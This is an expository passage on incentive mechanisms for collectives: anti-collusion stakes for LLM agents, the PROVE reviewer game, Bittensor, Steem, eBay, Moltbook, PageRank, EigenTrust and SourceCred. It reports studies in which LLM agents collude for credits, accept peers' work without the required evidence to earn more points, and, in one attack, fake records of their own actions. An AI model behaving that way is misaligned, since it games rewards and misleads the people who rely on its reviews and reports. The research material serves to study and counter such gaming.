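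In one simulation, ten agents run by language models competed for tasks that paid 100 credits each. Without stakes, all of them colluded when they could. A stake of 1,000 credits stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from colluding, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still had a collusion rate of 63 percent and needed a stake of about 2,000 to stop. When the models were set to answer more randomly, stopping nearly all collusion took 3,000 to 4,000 credits. Removing the informer's anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at 1,000 credits to 85 percent.

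The cryptography hides the informer among all ten agents, but if only two were in the plot, the other one knows who reported it. Colluders can exploit this by demanding deposits from one another and keeping an informer's share. The scheme also relies on an honest manager who can recognize real collusion.

The experiments don't confirm the theorem behind the scheme, either. In the theorem's worst case, with 1,000 tasks, the stake has to be 500 times the profit on a task. The largest stake tested was 40 times the pay, which is too small unless costs take up nearly all of the pay. The models may have stopped colluding because their instructions described the penalties, whether or not reporting was the better deal.

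### Reviewers that accept without evidence

Outcome checks that reward correct verdicts also reward guessing, because a reviewer who guesses that the work is sound will usually be right. Larger samples don't fix this. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the problem in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed for language models. Two agents each solve a task and then judge each other's answer, ten times in a row. The rules let an agent accept an answer only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

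The agents nevertheless earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. Since the other agent's answer is right 87 percent of the time, accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. After being told several times that its rejections were wrong, one agent wrote to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing."

Nearly every model tested drifted the same way. Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log in 14 to 85 percent of rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, the figure was 82 percent. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though the agents don't need to agree on it, because each would earn more by accepting without the log even if the other never did.

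A penalty for accepting bad work seems the obvious answer. Suppose accepting earns 1 point if the work is right and costs $1+\lambda$ points if it is wrong, while rejecting earns 1 point if the work is wrong and costs 1 if it is right. With $p$ now the chance that the work is right, accepting without evidence pays better whenever

$$p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p) - p, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

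At 87 percent, the extra penalty $\lambda$ must exceed 11. In the library, where 90 percent of changes are sound, it must exceed 16, and at 99 percent it must exceed 196. Careless reviewing therefore becomes more tempting as the programmers get better.

Luo and colleagues reward the evidence instead. A verdict backed by the complete log earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the work is right. Rejecting is therefore better than accepting whenever the log is missing, whatever the value of $p$, and an agent that can get the log does better by reading it.

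Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, was trained on this reward and then tested under the game's original feedback. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent, while the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in the same position.

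These results come from one game, and the largest gains come from runs in which the right policy was to reject everything. In those runs, the share of verdicts that accepted wrong answers fell from 10.5 to 0.5 percent. Across all runs, in half of which the agents could send the log, it fell from 9.8 to 4.0 percent. This implies that where checking was possible, the share fell only from about 9 to 7.5 percent, so the quality of the reviews improved much less.

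The method also needs a mechanical test of whether the evidence arrived, and evidence that the agents can't forge. Luo and colleagues mention that agents involved in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had faked records of their own actions. For the library, the log could come from a test server that neither B nor D controls. D would then lose credits for approving a change without a log, even if the change later proved to be fine. No server can certify that a change is readable or worth having, so a person still needs to check those parts of a review occasionally.

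### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO, rewards agreement with real money. Each of its subnets has its own kind of task, which "miners" perform and "validators" score. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41 percent of newly minted TAO goes to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the subnet's creator. The network takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and trims scores too far from it. Validators who deviate from the consensus earn less.

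The trimming protects miners' pay from dishonest validators as long as those validators together hold less than half of the stake. But it gives validators the same reason to copy each other that D had for accepting everything. Validators published their scores on the blockchain, so a newcomer could skip the evaluation, submit an average of the published scores and collect the reward. Bittensor's developers call this weight copying. A copier can even earn more per staked token than an honest validator, because measurement errors pull the honest validator's scores away from the median.

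The developers' main countermeasure is to have validators submit encrypted scores and reveal them only after a delay, so copiers have to work from old scores. How much this hurts copiers depends on how quickly the miners' performance changes. Suppose an honest validator's scores are typically off by 3 percent and the true scores drift by 1 percent a day. A one-day-old copy is then closer to the consensus than a fresh evaluation, and copying becomes less accurate only once the delay exceeds three days. In a subnet where the same miners stay on top for weeks, even a delay that long may do little. A long delay also makes miners who improve wait longer for better pay.

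It is harder to say how much the delay has reduced copying in practice. A fair measurement would compare what copiers and independent validators earn per staked token before and after a subnet introduces the delay. But copiers are hard to identify from their scores, because a validator who evaluates miners accurately will also give scores close to the median.

Some subnets can rely less on agreement because validators can repeat the work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a Bittensor subnet that trains AI models across many miners' computers. Validators monitor randomly assigned miners, rerun part of their training and compare the results with the miners' own. A miner can't pass this check by submitting whatever is popular. A validator could still skip the rerun and copy another validator's score, unless somebody occasionally repeats the training that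 validator was supposed to rerun.

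## Votes and ratings that members give each other

Rerunning someone's work takes time, so many collectives rely on votes and ratings instead. In the library, everyone who has used B's search function or waited for D's review can say how useful it was. These ratings take almost no effort to give, but raters may want something in return. Peer prediction rewards raters according to one another's reports, yet a rater may care more about how the person being rated will respond than about that reward.

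### Praise for praise

Suppose each of the five maintainers gets 20 credits a week to distribute among the other four. If all of them give 5 credits to each colleague, everyone receives 20. Now A and B agree to give each other all their credits, while C, D and E carry on as before.

| Credits received per week | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives evenly | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
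| A and B swap | 35 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B swap, C and D swap | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A and B each gain 15 credits a week without doing anything for the library, so the swap is an incentive loop. It is also easy to sustain, because A can't keep the 20 credits and so loses nothing by giving them all to B. If B went back to giving evenly, A's income would drop from 35 to 20, and A could retaliate the week after. C and D can protect themselves with a swap of their own, but then E, the only one still giving honestly, gets nothing.

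If the rules let members vote for themselves, they don't even need a partner.

### Steem's reward pool

Steemit is a social media site that pays users for writing posts and voting on them. It runs on the Steem blockchain, whose token is STEEM. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) describes how the payments worked in 2018.

The blockchain minted about 53,800 STEEM a day for a pool that rewarded posts. Users had to lock up STEEM as a stake for their votes to count, and a vote's weight was proportional to the stake. Withdrawing the stake took 13 weeks. A full-strength vote used about 2 percent of the user's voting power, which recovered by 20 percentage points a day, so a user could keep casting about ten such votes a day. Seven days after publication, a post received a share of the pool in proportion to its weighted votes. The author got at least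 75 percent of that share, and the voters, known as curators, split the rest.

Curators earned more by voting early. If votes worth $b$ had come before a curator's own vote, worth $v$, and the final total was $T$, the curator's share of the curators' part was

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+v}-\sqrt{b}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

When a Steem post received four equal votes, the first voter earned 50 percent of the voters' reward and the last earned 13 percent. To keep bots from voting before anybody had read a post, Steem gave the author part of the reward for any vote cast in the first 30 minutes. Li and Palanisamy found that voting still peaked six seconds after publication, and again at 1,803 seconds, just after the penalty ended. Six seconds is too short to read a post, so many voters, or their programs, must have been choosing on some other basis, such as the author's name.

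Weighting votes by stake removes the advantage of Sybil identities, since ten accounts with a tenth of the stake each have no more influence than one account with all of it. But it also makes the ranking depend on what large stakeholders like. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) proves that even if everyone votes honestly, Steem's rules guarantee a correct ranking only if all voters have equal stakes and there are at most 70 posts. The limit is 70 because a member's voting budget takes about 2.4 hours to recover from a full-strength vote, so 70 such votes just fit into a week. Outside these conditions, there is always some set of posts for which the wrong one ends up on top, though that doesn't mean it happens often.

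#### Voting for oneself

Steem let users vote for their own posts. Monteoliva Mosteiro (2018), in *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation*, worked out from the source code that a full-strength vote for oneself pays about

$$SP \cdot \frac{D}{50},$$

where $SP$ is the voter's stake and $D$ depends only on totals for the whole platform. The quality of the post has no effect on the payment.

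A user who casts 1 percent of all the vote weight directs 538 STEEM a day. If the user votes only for their own posts, they collect all 538, as both author and curator. The early-voting penalty doesn't reduce this total, because it goes to the author. If they vote for other people's posts instead, they earn only the curator's share of a quarter, about 135 STEEM a day on average. *EIP FAQ*, a post by supporters of a reform, also claims that voting without regard to content paid four times as much as honest curation.

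A very good curator could earn more than average. If $n$ users with equal stakes vote for a post and each vote adds 1 STEEM to its payout, the first voter receives $\sqrt{n}/4$ STEEM, ignoring the early-voting penalty. A self-vote pays 1 STEEM. Finding good posts therefore paid better than self-voting only for someone who voted first on posts that received more than 16 such votes.

Kiayias and colleagues simulated how selfish voters affect a ranking. They placed a worthless post at the bottom of a list of 100 and had between 1 and 100 selfish users vote only for it, alongside 100 honest voters. Once the selfish group passed a certain size, a few extra members seriously damaged the ranking.

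#### Buying votes

A user with a large stake can profit without writing posts by selling votes to authors. Suppose a vote adds 10 STEEM to a post's payout, of which 7.5 go to the author. If the author pays 7 STEEM for the vote, the author gains 0.5 and a higher place in the ranking. The seller receives the 7 plus a curation reward of 2.5, for a total of 9.5 STEEM, nearly as much as the 10 from a self-vote.

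To measure this trade, Li and Palanisamy looked for payments where the message contained only a link to the sender's own recent post and the recipient then voted for that post within the seven-day window. They found 2.9 million, or 16.17 percent of all transfers between March 2016 and August 2018. One recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly 1 million dollars. Many of the sellers were bots that rented their voting power from large stakeholders, one of whom earned more than 1.5 million dollars in rent.

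This is strong evidence that users bought votes, because few innocent payments would fit the pattern. But the 16 percent is a share of transfers, so it doesn't measure what share of votes or rewards was for sale. The method also misses payments in other currencies.

#### The 2019 rule changes

In 2019, Steemit, the company that runs the site, backed three changes to Steem's rules. Its *Improving the Economics of Steem* lists self-voting and renting stake to bots among the problems to solve. According to its *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*, authors and curators would now each get half of a post's reward. A self-voter would then earn twice as much as the average curator, down from four times as much. By the same formula as before, voting first would earn more than self-voting once a post attracts more than 4 equal votes, instead of 16. Self-voters would lose their advantage over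 the average curator only if curators received the whole reward, which would leave authors with nothing.

Steem introduced a new reward curve that paid less for posts that would have earned under 20 STEEM and more for the rest. People who voted for their own posts now lost money if they spread their votes over many small posts, and if they concentrated their votes, other users could see what they were doing. Honest writers with few readers also earned less. In *Reward Curve Deep Dive*, vandeberg explains that Steem had originally used a steeper curve, which gave large accounts more influence for each unit of stake.

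Users could also now cast some free downvotes, which reduce a post's reward. *The Economic Theory of HF21's EIP* puts the allowance at a quarter of a user's voting power. Before the change, anyone who downvoted a self-voter used up voting power that could have earned curation rewards. Free downvotes reduce this loss for users who police the site, but also for those who attack a rival.

It is hard to tell how well the changes worked. Before they took effect, a user's post, *A serious attempt at repairing the STEEM Economic Improvement Proposal*, applied the planned rules to several weeks of past transactions. It found little evidence in their favor, except that they lowered the returns on buying votes. But old votes can't show how people would vote under new rules. Smartsteem, a service that sold votes, planned to adapt by raising its minimum purchase, according to *The Future*. Long-term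 comparisons are difficult because much of the community moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain, in early 2020.

### Retaliation on eBay

Members who rate each other can punish criticism as well as exchange praise. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other publicly as positive, neutral or negative, and either could read the other's rating before responding. In data from 1999, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that more than 99 percent of buyers' ratings were positive. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood later estimated, from sales of rare coins, that about a fifth of buyers had been at least mildly dissatisfied. Many of those dissatisfied buyers apparently left no rating.

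In *Engineering Trust* (2013), Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels examined some 700,000 eBay transactions. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's often came soon after the buyer's. This timing makes retaliation the more likely explanation, though a sale that goes wrong can also annoy both people. In 2008, eBay said sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did.

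Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested two remedies in a laboratory market where participants traded for real money. In one version, neither side could see the other's rating until both had submitted one or time ran out. In the other, the old system stayed, but buyers could also give a second rating that sellers couldn't answer. Both versions made ratings a better guide to how sellers behaved and made trading more successful. Participants gave fewer ratings when they couldn't see the other side's first, probably in part because a good rating no longer prompted one in return.

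eBay chose the one-way rating and introduced it in 2007. Buyers could award up to five stars for such things as accurate descriptions and quick shipping, and sellers saw only averages. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found that buyers used the stars to make finer distinctions than they made in public, and didn't leave fewer public ratings.

In 2008, eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that buyers became more satisfied afterwards, while sellers didn't leave the site any faster than before. They concluded that the existing sellers had begun to treat buyers better. But sellers lost a way to warn one another about buyers who don't pay.

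### Ratings that rise every year

Ratings can become uninformative even if nobody retaliates. *Reputation Inflation* (Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, 2018) studied a website where employers hire freelancers and rate them after each job. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars out of 5 between 2007 and 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

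Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute this to employers' reluctance to harm the people they rate. When the average was 3.74, an employer could give four stars for decent work and still help the freelancer. At 4.85, four stars would make it harder for the freelancer to find another job, so the employer gives five. This raises the average and puts more pressure on the next employer. The average stops rising only near the top of the scale, where good and excellent freelancers have similar ratings.

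Some of the increase may be real, since freelancers could have improved. But the site also asked employers for private ratings that freelancers couldn't see, and these didn't rise along with the public ones. When the site later began showing other employers the averages of the private ratings, those ratings started to rise too, as one would expect if employers were trying to avoid harming freelancers.

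### Votes that agents do not cast

Agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, can vote posts and comments up or down, and the forum keeps a reputation score, called karma, for each agent. Karma earns no money, so agents have little reason to trade votes or to vote at all.

For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts from Moltbook's first 40 days. Of these, 53.9 percent had no upvotes and 99.1 percent had no downvotes. Among 6.7 million comments, 97.3 percent had no upvotes. A post's length was almost unrelated to its upvotes, with a correlation of 0.063 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had published only four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes on Moltbook "carry no signal."

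Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. In a sample of 3,050 posts, they found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and they call karma a "robust indicator" of trust among agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001 between the same two quantities. Differences between the samples may explain the gap. Their sample had more than 100,000 agent profiles, with a median karma of 1, whereas Ting and colleagues studied a much smaller group of agents who had written posts. A few accounts with very high karma and few followers can also pull such a correlation toward zero.

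Neither data set can show whether votes reflect quality, because neither includes a separate measure of quality. A long post isn't necessarily a good one, so the lack of a relation between length and votes proves little. Visibility could raise both an agent's karma and its follower count, so a correlation between them isn't evidence that the agent is reliable. A better test would have people judge a random sample of posts without seeing the votes, then compare their judgments with the votes.

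The data from Zerhoudi and colleagues show that readers can learn little from most vote counts. When hardly anyone votes down, a bad post and one that nobody has read both have a score of zero. But the figure of 53.9 percent partly reflects periods of mass posting. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) removed spam from the data before analyzing the first three weeks, and their figures imply that at least half of the posts in each period had an upvote. Moltbook relied on its operators rather than downvotes to remove most of the spam. They deleted some 57,000 posts, most of which were attempts to mint tokens.

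Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents rarely voted because nobody had told them to at the right moment. Agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook every half hour and followed it, and until March the checklist included commenting but not upvoting. After a redesign added upvoting, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. These figures provide little support for the explanation, because there were only four days of data after the redesign and several other changes were made at the same time.

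### What the defenses cost

A collective can make trading ratings harder in several ways. *Simultaneous reveal* hides each rating until both sides have submitted one. In an experiment on the rental site Airbnb, Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz found that it reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. Participants also left more reviews, unlike in the eBay laboratory, perhaps because they were curious to read what the other side had written. But hiding ratings delays warnings, so a bad host can mislead more guests in the meantime. It also wouldn't stop A and B from trading ratings, because they can check at the end of each week whether the other kept the agreement.

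*Private ratings* make that check harder and remove much of the reason to inflate a rating out of kindness. But they work poorly in a small group. If B broke the agreement and gave evenly, A's total would fall from 35 to 20, and A would know why without seeing the ratings. The library could publish totals only every few months, but then members would wait longer to learn what they were doing badly. Members also can't defend themselves against a false accusation if they can't see it.

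*A limited budget of votes* prevents inflation because nobody can give everyone the top mark. The maintainers' 20 credits are such a budget. They limit how much A and B can pass to each other but don't stop them from swapping. A limited budget also means that B can thank C only by giving less to D, and that a week in which everybody did excellent work looks like any other.

*Discounting reciprocal votes* targets the swap directly, but a simple version can make the problem worse. Suppose the library counts only a quarter of the credits that two members give each other. A's 20 credits from B then count as 5. A gave nothing to C, D or E, so the 15 credits from them count in full, which brings A's total to 20. C and D gave each other 5 credits, as did C and E, so C's 10 credits count as 2.5. A now receives eight times as much as C, compared with 3.5 times without the discount.

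It would be better to discount only the part of an exchange above an even share of 5 credits. C would keep all 10 credits, and A would receive 23.75. But A, B and C could avoid this discount too if A gave everything to B, B to C and C to A, because no two of them would have exchanged anything. To catch them, the library would have to look for circles as well as pairs, and three maintainers who really do depend on one another's work could easily form such a circle.

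## Reputation passed along links between contributions

To catch a circle in which A gives to B, B to C and C back to A, the library has to check who vouches for the members doing the vouching. Some reputation systems do this by giving more weight to votes from members whom well-regarded members support. The same idea works for pieces of work. If many useful changes rely on B's search function, B can receive part of the credit for them.

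### PageRank

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed PageRank in the 1990s to rank web pages. It treats a link from one page to another as an endorsement. Each page passes most of its score on, divided equally among the pages it links to. If $r(v)$ is the score of page $v$, $N$ the number of pages and $k(u)$ the number of links on page $u$, then

$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{k(u)},$$

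where the sum covers all pages $u$ that link to $v$. The damping factor $d$, usually 0.85, is the fraction of its score that a page passes on. The first term is a base share that every page receives just for existing. Since each score depends on other scores, a computer starts from a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) explains a page's score as the fraction of time someone would spend on that page during an endless random walk. At each step, the person has a 15 percent chance of jumping to a random page and otherwise follows a random link from the current one.

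### A farm of ten fake pages

Suppose C has a page that nobody links to, so its score is one base share, $b$. C then creates ten fake pages. Each links only to C's page, and C's page links to all ten. Let $T$ be the score of C's page and $F$ the score of each fake page. Then

$$T = b + 0.85 \times 10F \quad\text{and}\quad F = b + 0.85 \times \frac{T}{10}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $T = 9.5b + 0.85^2\,T$, so

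$$T = \frac{9.5\,b}{1 - 0.85^2} = \frac{9.5\,b}{0.2775} \approx 34\,b.$$

C's page now has 34 times its original score, though no one else has endorsed it. That is about five times the average page's score of about 6.7 base shares. Each further fake page adds about 3 base shares.

The fake pages collect base shares and pass them to C's page, which alone would raise its score to 9.5 base shares. The links from C's page back to the fake pages then multiply that score by 3.6, because 72 percent of the credit that leaves C's page returns two steps later, 72 percent of that returns again, and so on.

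Ten pages are a tiny part of the web, but ten added accounts would dominate a small collective. If the five maintainers used PageRank to score one another and C added ten accounts, C would control 11 of the 15 accounts. If no other account linked to those 11, they would together hold 11/15 of all reputation, or 73 percent, and C's main account alone would hold 34 percent.

### Credit that starts from trusted members

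The obvious fix is to give a base share only to a few trusted pages, so that all credit in the system starts from them. Fake pages then have no credit of their own to pass on, and an isolated farm of them scores zero however large it is.

But C may have earned some credit honestly. If links from outside the farm bring C's page an amount $x$, the two-way links still return 72 percent of what C's page passes on, and its score is

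$$T = \frac{x}{1 - 0.85^2} \approx 3.6\,x.$$

One fake page is enough for this, and ten do no better.

| C's page | Every page gets a base share $b$ | Only trusted pages get one |
|---|---|---|
| No links to it | $b$ | 0 |
| Ten fake pages link to it, no links back | $9.5b$ | 0 |
| Ten fake pages, links both ways | $34b$ | 0 |
| The same, plus credit $x$ from outside | $34b + 3.6x$ | $3.6x$ |

The multiplication comes from counting the same credit every time it goes around the loop. Hopcroft and Sheldon therefore count only first visits. Their score for a page is the chance that the random walk reaches it before the first jump. The walk's path after it arrives doesn't affect the score, so C can't raise its own score by choosing where to link. If walks start only from trusted pages, the loop adds nothing, and C keeps the credit it received from outside. But if every page can start a walk,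 the farm still lifts C's page to 9.5 times its original score, because the fake pages give the walk ten more places to start.

C can still affect others, since C decides who gets the credit that passes through its page. By withdrawing a link, C can lower D's score by the part that came through C. But Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that a page can't overtake one with at least twice its score just by changing its own links.

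### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the same approach to file-sharing networks, where people download files directly from one another's computers. Malicious members answered almost any request with a fake file. Because they could produce endless fakes, identifying these members made more sense than identifying the fake files.

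In EigenTrust, member $i$ counts its satisfactory downloads from member $j$ and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. Call the result $s_{ij}$. The system then converts these counts into shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij}, 0)}.$$

Suppose B has had eight good experiences and two bad ones with C, and two good ones with D. Subtracting bad from good gives 6 for C and 2 for D, so B gives C 75 percent of its trust and D 25 percent. The shares always add up to 100 percent, which stops a member from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives zero trust both to a member who has cheated B and to one B has never met, and that it doesn't let B show that everyone it knows is mediocre.

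The system then updates all members' reputations together:

$$\vec{t}^{\,(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T}\,\vec{t}^{\,(k)} + a\,\vec{p}.$$

Here $\vec{t}^{\,(k)}$ lists the reputations after $k$ rounds, and $C$ is the table of the shares $c_{ij}$. Multiplying by its transpose $C^T$ adds up the trust each member receives, weighted by the reputation of whoever gives it. The list $\vec{p}$ identifies the members the network trusts from the outset, and $a$ is the fraction of credit that starts from them in each round. With $a = 0.15$, if B has a reputation of 0.2, C receives $0.85 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.1275$ from B.

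Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. To see why, suppose the library starts with B and E as its trusted members, each with half of the starting credit. If E joins a group whose members trust only each other, credit enters the group through E and leaves only when it restarts from B and E. The group ends up with at least half of all the reputation in the system.

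Kamvar and colleagues reported that, in simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced unsatisfactory downloads even when up to 70 percent of members were malicious and cooperated. Pre-trusted members break up such groups by drawing credit out of them in each round, but two members who have earned outside credit can still multiply it in a loop, as C did. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) found that EigenTrust worked very well against three kinds of attack but poorly against one that combined two types of malicious members. For example, some accounts in a group could do honest work and pass the resulting trust to accounts that cheat.

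### Why equal treatment allows Sybil identities

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function can resist fake accounts. A reputation function is symmetric if it treats everyone alike, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of links and not on whose links they are. If two members swapped all their links, they would also swap scores. PageRank is symmetric when every page gets the same base share, but not when only trusted pages get one.

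Suppose B ranks above C under some symmetric function. C creates a fake copy of every member of the collective, including B and C itself, and copies every link. The real and fake networks are now identical, so the function gives the fake B the same score as the real B. C controls the fake B, so C now has an account that ranks as high as B. This works against every symmetric function except those that always rank everyone equally.

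A program can copy a whole collective, but the attack often needs much less than that. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) lists a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can resist even an agent limited to one extra account.

A reputation function must therefore treat some members differently, but that isn't enough. PageRank with trusted pages does so, and a loop with one fake page can still raise C's rank. Maximum flow does better. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount one member trusts another, and C's score is the most that can flow to C from a trusted member. Suppose B is the trusted member. If B trusts C with 10 credits and D with 5, and D trusts C with 5, then up to 15 credits can flow from B to C. If C creates ten accounts that trust one another with 1,000 credits each, none of them can score more than 15, because any flow to them must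 pass through the links from B and D to C.

C can still improve its rank by lowering another member's score. Suppose C has a score of 10, and D has 12, of which 10 flows through C. If C stops trusting D, D falls to 2 and C moves ahead. Loiseau gives another method, PathRank, that also prevents this. It ranks members by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting member, where stronger trust counts as a shorter link. If D's shortest chain runs through C, C is closer to the start and already ranks above D. If it doesn't, C can't lengthen it. But the number of people who trust a member doesn't affect that member's rank, so someone with one good chain ranks as high as someone with twenty equally good ones.

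#### The cost to newcomers

A newcomer whom nobody trusts looks just like a fake account, so any system that gives fake accounts nothing must also give this newcomer nothing, however good their work is. Kamvar and colleagues wanted newcomers to start without an advantage, so that members with bad reputations couldn't benefit from rejoining under new names. But an honest newcomer may need a reputation to get the work that would earn them one.

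A trusted member therefore has to take a risk on each newcomer. In the library, B could give newcomers a small amount of trust after reading one of their changes. This takes B's time and makes B a gatekeeper. People whom B already knows will start with an advantage, and mistakes in choosing the trusted members will affect everyone's score.

### Limiting payments by the flow of trust

A limit on each account's score doesn't necessarily limit the accounts' combined payment. In the example above, each of C's ten accounts could have a score of 15. If the library paid every account according to its score, C would receive 150 credits based on 15 credits of trust.

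*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system for AI agents that avoids this by using up trust whenever somebody relies on it. A buyer can pay a seller only if enough unused trust connects them. The payment reserves that amount on every link between them, so nobody else can use it in the meantime. If B pays one of C's accounts 10 credits, only 5 remain for the other nine. At any moment, honest buyers can have no more at risk with C's accounts than the total trust that honest agents have extended to those accounts, however many C has. Earlier systems used similar limits for other purposes. SumUp limits how many votes a group of fake accounts can cast, and Bazaar limits how much buyers in an online marketplace can lose to fraud.

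If the buyer's feedback is positive, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer also extends the seller new trust equal to the payment. Neutral feedback only frees the reserved trust. Negative feedback destroys it, so the agents who vouched for a cheat lose some of their ability to vouch for that cheat again.

A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee to receive the same amount of trust from one of the system's trusted agents. A seller who pays 10 credits and then cheats a buyer out of 10 only breaks even, and loses the trust if the buyer reports the fraud. But if the buyer doesn't notice before the deadline, the system treats the missing feedback as neutral and frees the trust, so the seller can cheat the next buyer for a profit of 10 credits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the losses possible at one moment, not to the total over time.

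A simulation tested AgentValve and two ordinary reputation scores on a network with up to 10,000 fake accounts. The two scores, which summed feedback from anyone, let payments grow in proportion to the number of accounts, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. This confirms that the program follows the theorem. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the other two systems were set up to grant every new account the same amount.

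The tests with honest payments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum payments made after the launch of ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents. With routes of up to ten links, only half of the sample payments went through, and 44 percent failed because buyer and seller weren't linked by enough trust on any route. In a larger artificial network, where each agent trusted six others, every payment went through. A young market with few connections would therefore have to turn away many honest buyers or give out more trust than its members have earned.

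Malicious buyers can also damage the network by giving honest sellers negative feedback, which destroys trust along the whole route. With routes of up to ten links, each credit a malicious buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most 9 credits of trust between honest agents. A rival might still consider the attack worth the price.

Reserving trust for each payment addresses a problem that reputation scores leave unsolved. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that systems in which agents work for one another need stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's to resist the most profitable Sybil attacks.

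### SourceCred: paying along a graph of contributions

SourceCred is a program based on these ideas that open-source communities can run to divide rewards. The community that developed it used it to pay its own members. Protocol Labs, a company that supported the project, explains the calculation in detail in *SourceCred* (2020).

The program first collects records from the platforms a community uses, such as the code-hosting site GitHub and the forum software Discourse. It turns these records into a contribution graph, a network whose points are people and pieces of work. Links connect each piece of work to its author and to whatever it builds on or mentions. A forum reply, for example, links to its author and to the post it answers.

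Credit, called Cred, then flows along the links much as rank does in PageRank. The community sets weights on contributions, which determine where new Cred enters the graph, and weights on links, which determine how a contribution divides its Cred. A fixed share, $\alpha$, of the Cred at each node returns to the seed node, which supplies new Cred. The higher $\alpha$ is, the closer Cred stays to where it entered.

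Suppose the library uses $\alpha = 0.1$, and B's search function links to B with a weight of 2 and to C's report of the slow code with a weight of 1. Of every 10 Cred that reach the search function, 1 returns to the source, 6 go to B and 3 go to C's report, which passes most of its Cred on to C. If the community raises the weight of reports to 2, B and the report get 4.5 each. Finally, the program rescales the scores so that the members' Cred adds up to the amount the community has minted.

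#### Who can create Cred

SourceCred's *How Cred Works* advises communities not to mint Cred for forum posts, because people could write hundreds of worthless ones. It suggests minting Cred for likes instead, since a like shows that somebody else found the post valuable. A community can also ignore members' likes on their own posts and count only likes from trusted users.

Letting only trusted users' likes create Cred makes the most difference, because otherwise C's ten fake accounts could like C's posts and supply the farm with credit, as base shares did in PageRank. If C and D were both trusted, they could still like each other's posts, so the scheme remains open to the kind of exchange that Steem's voters practiced.

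#### From Cred to Grain

Members can't transfer or sell Cred. They earn Grain, a token, according to how much Cred they have. In early 2020, SourceCred issued 15,000 Grain a week. It divided 20 percent of this according to the Cred each member had earned in the past week. The other 80 percent went to members whose total payments were below what their lifetime Cred entitled them to.

This lets the community correct mistakes. Cred is recalculated from the whole history, so someone whose work goes unnoticed for a year can receive back pay once others start to build on it. Recalculation also corrects overpayment. Suppose C has farmed 20 percent of all Cred and received 20,000 of the first 100,000 Grain. The community notices and changes the weights, and C's share falls to 5 percent, so C has been overpaid by 15,000 Grain. If C goes on earning 5 percent of the Cred, C still receives 150 Grain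 a week from the smaller part of the budget but nothing from the larger part for 25 weeks. By then the community has issued 475,000 Grain in total, and C has received 5 percent of it.

According to SourceCred's documentation, ill-gotten Cred will disappear after such a correction, but the Grain won't if C has already sold it. Such a sale was possible because Protocol Labs was buying Grain from contributors. The same problem arises when an agent can keep an advance by leaving, and it is a good reason to make the weekly payment small compared with the long-term one.

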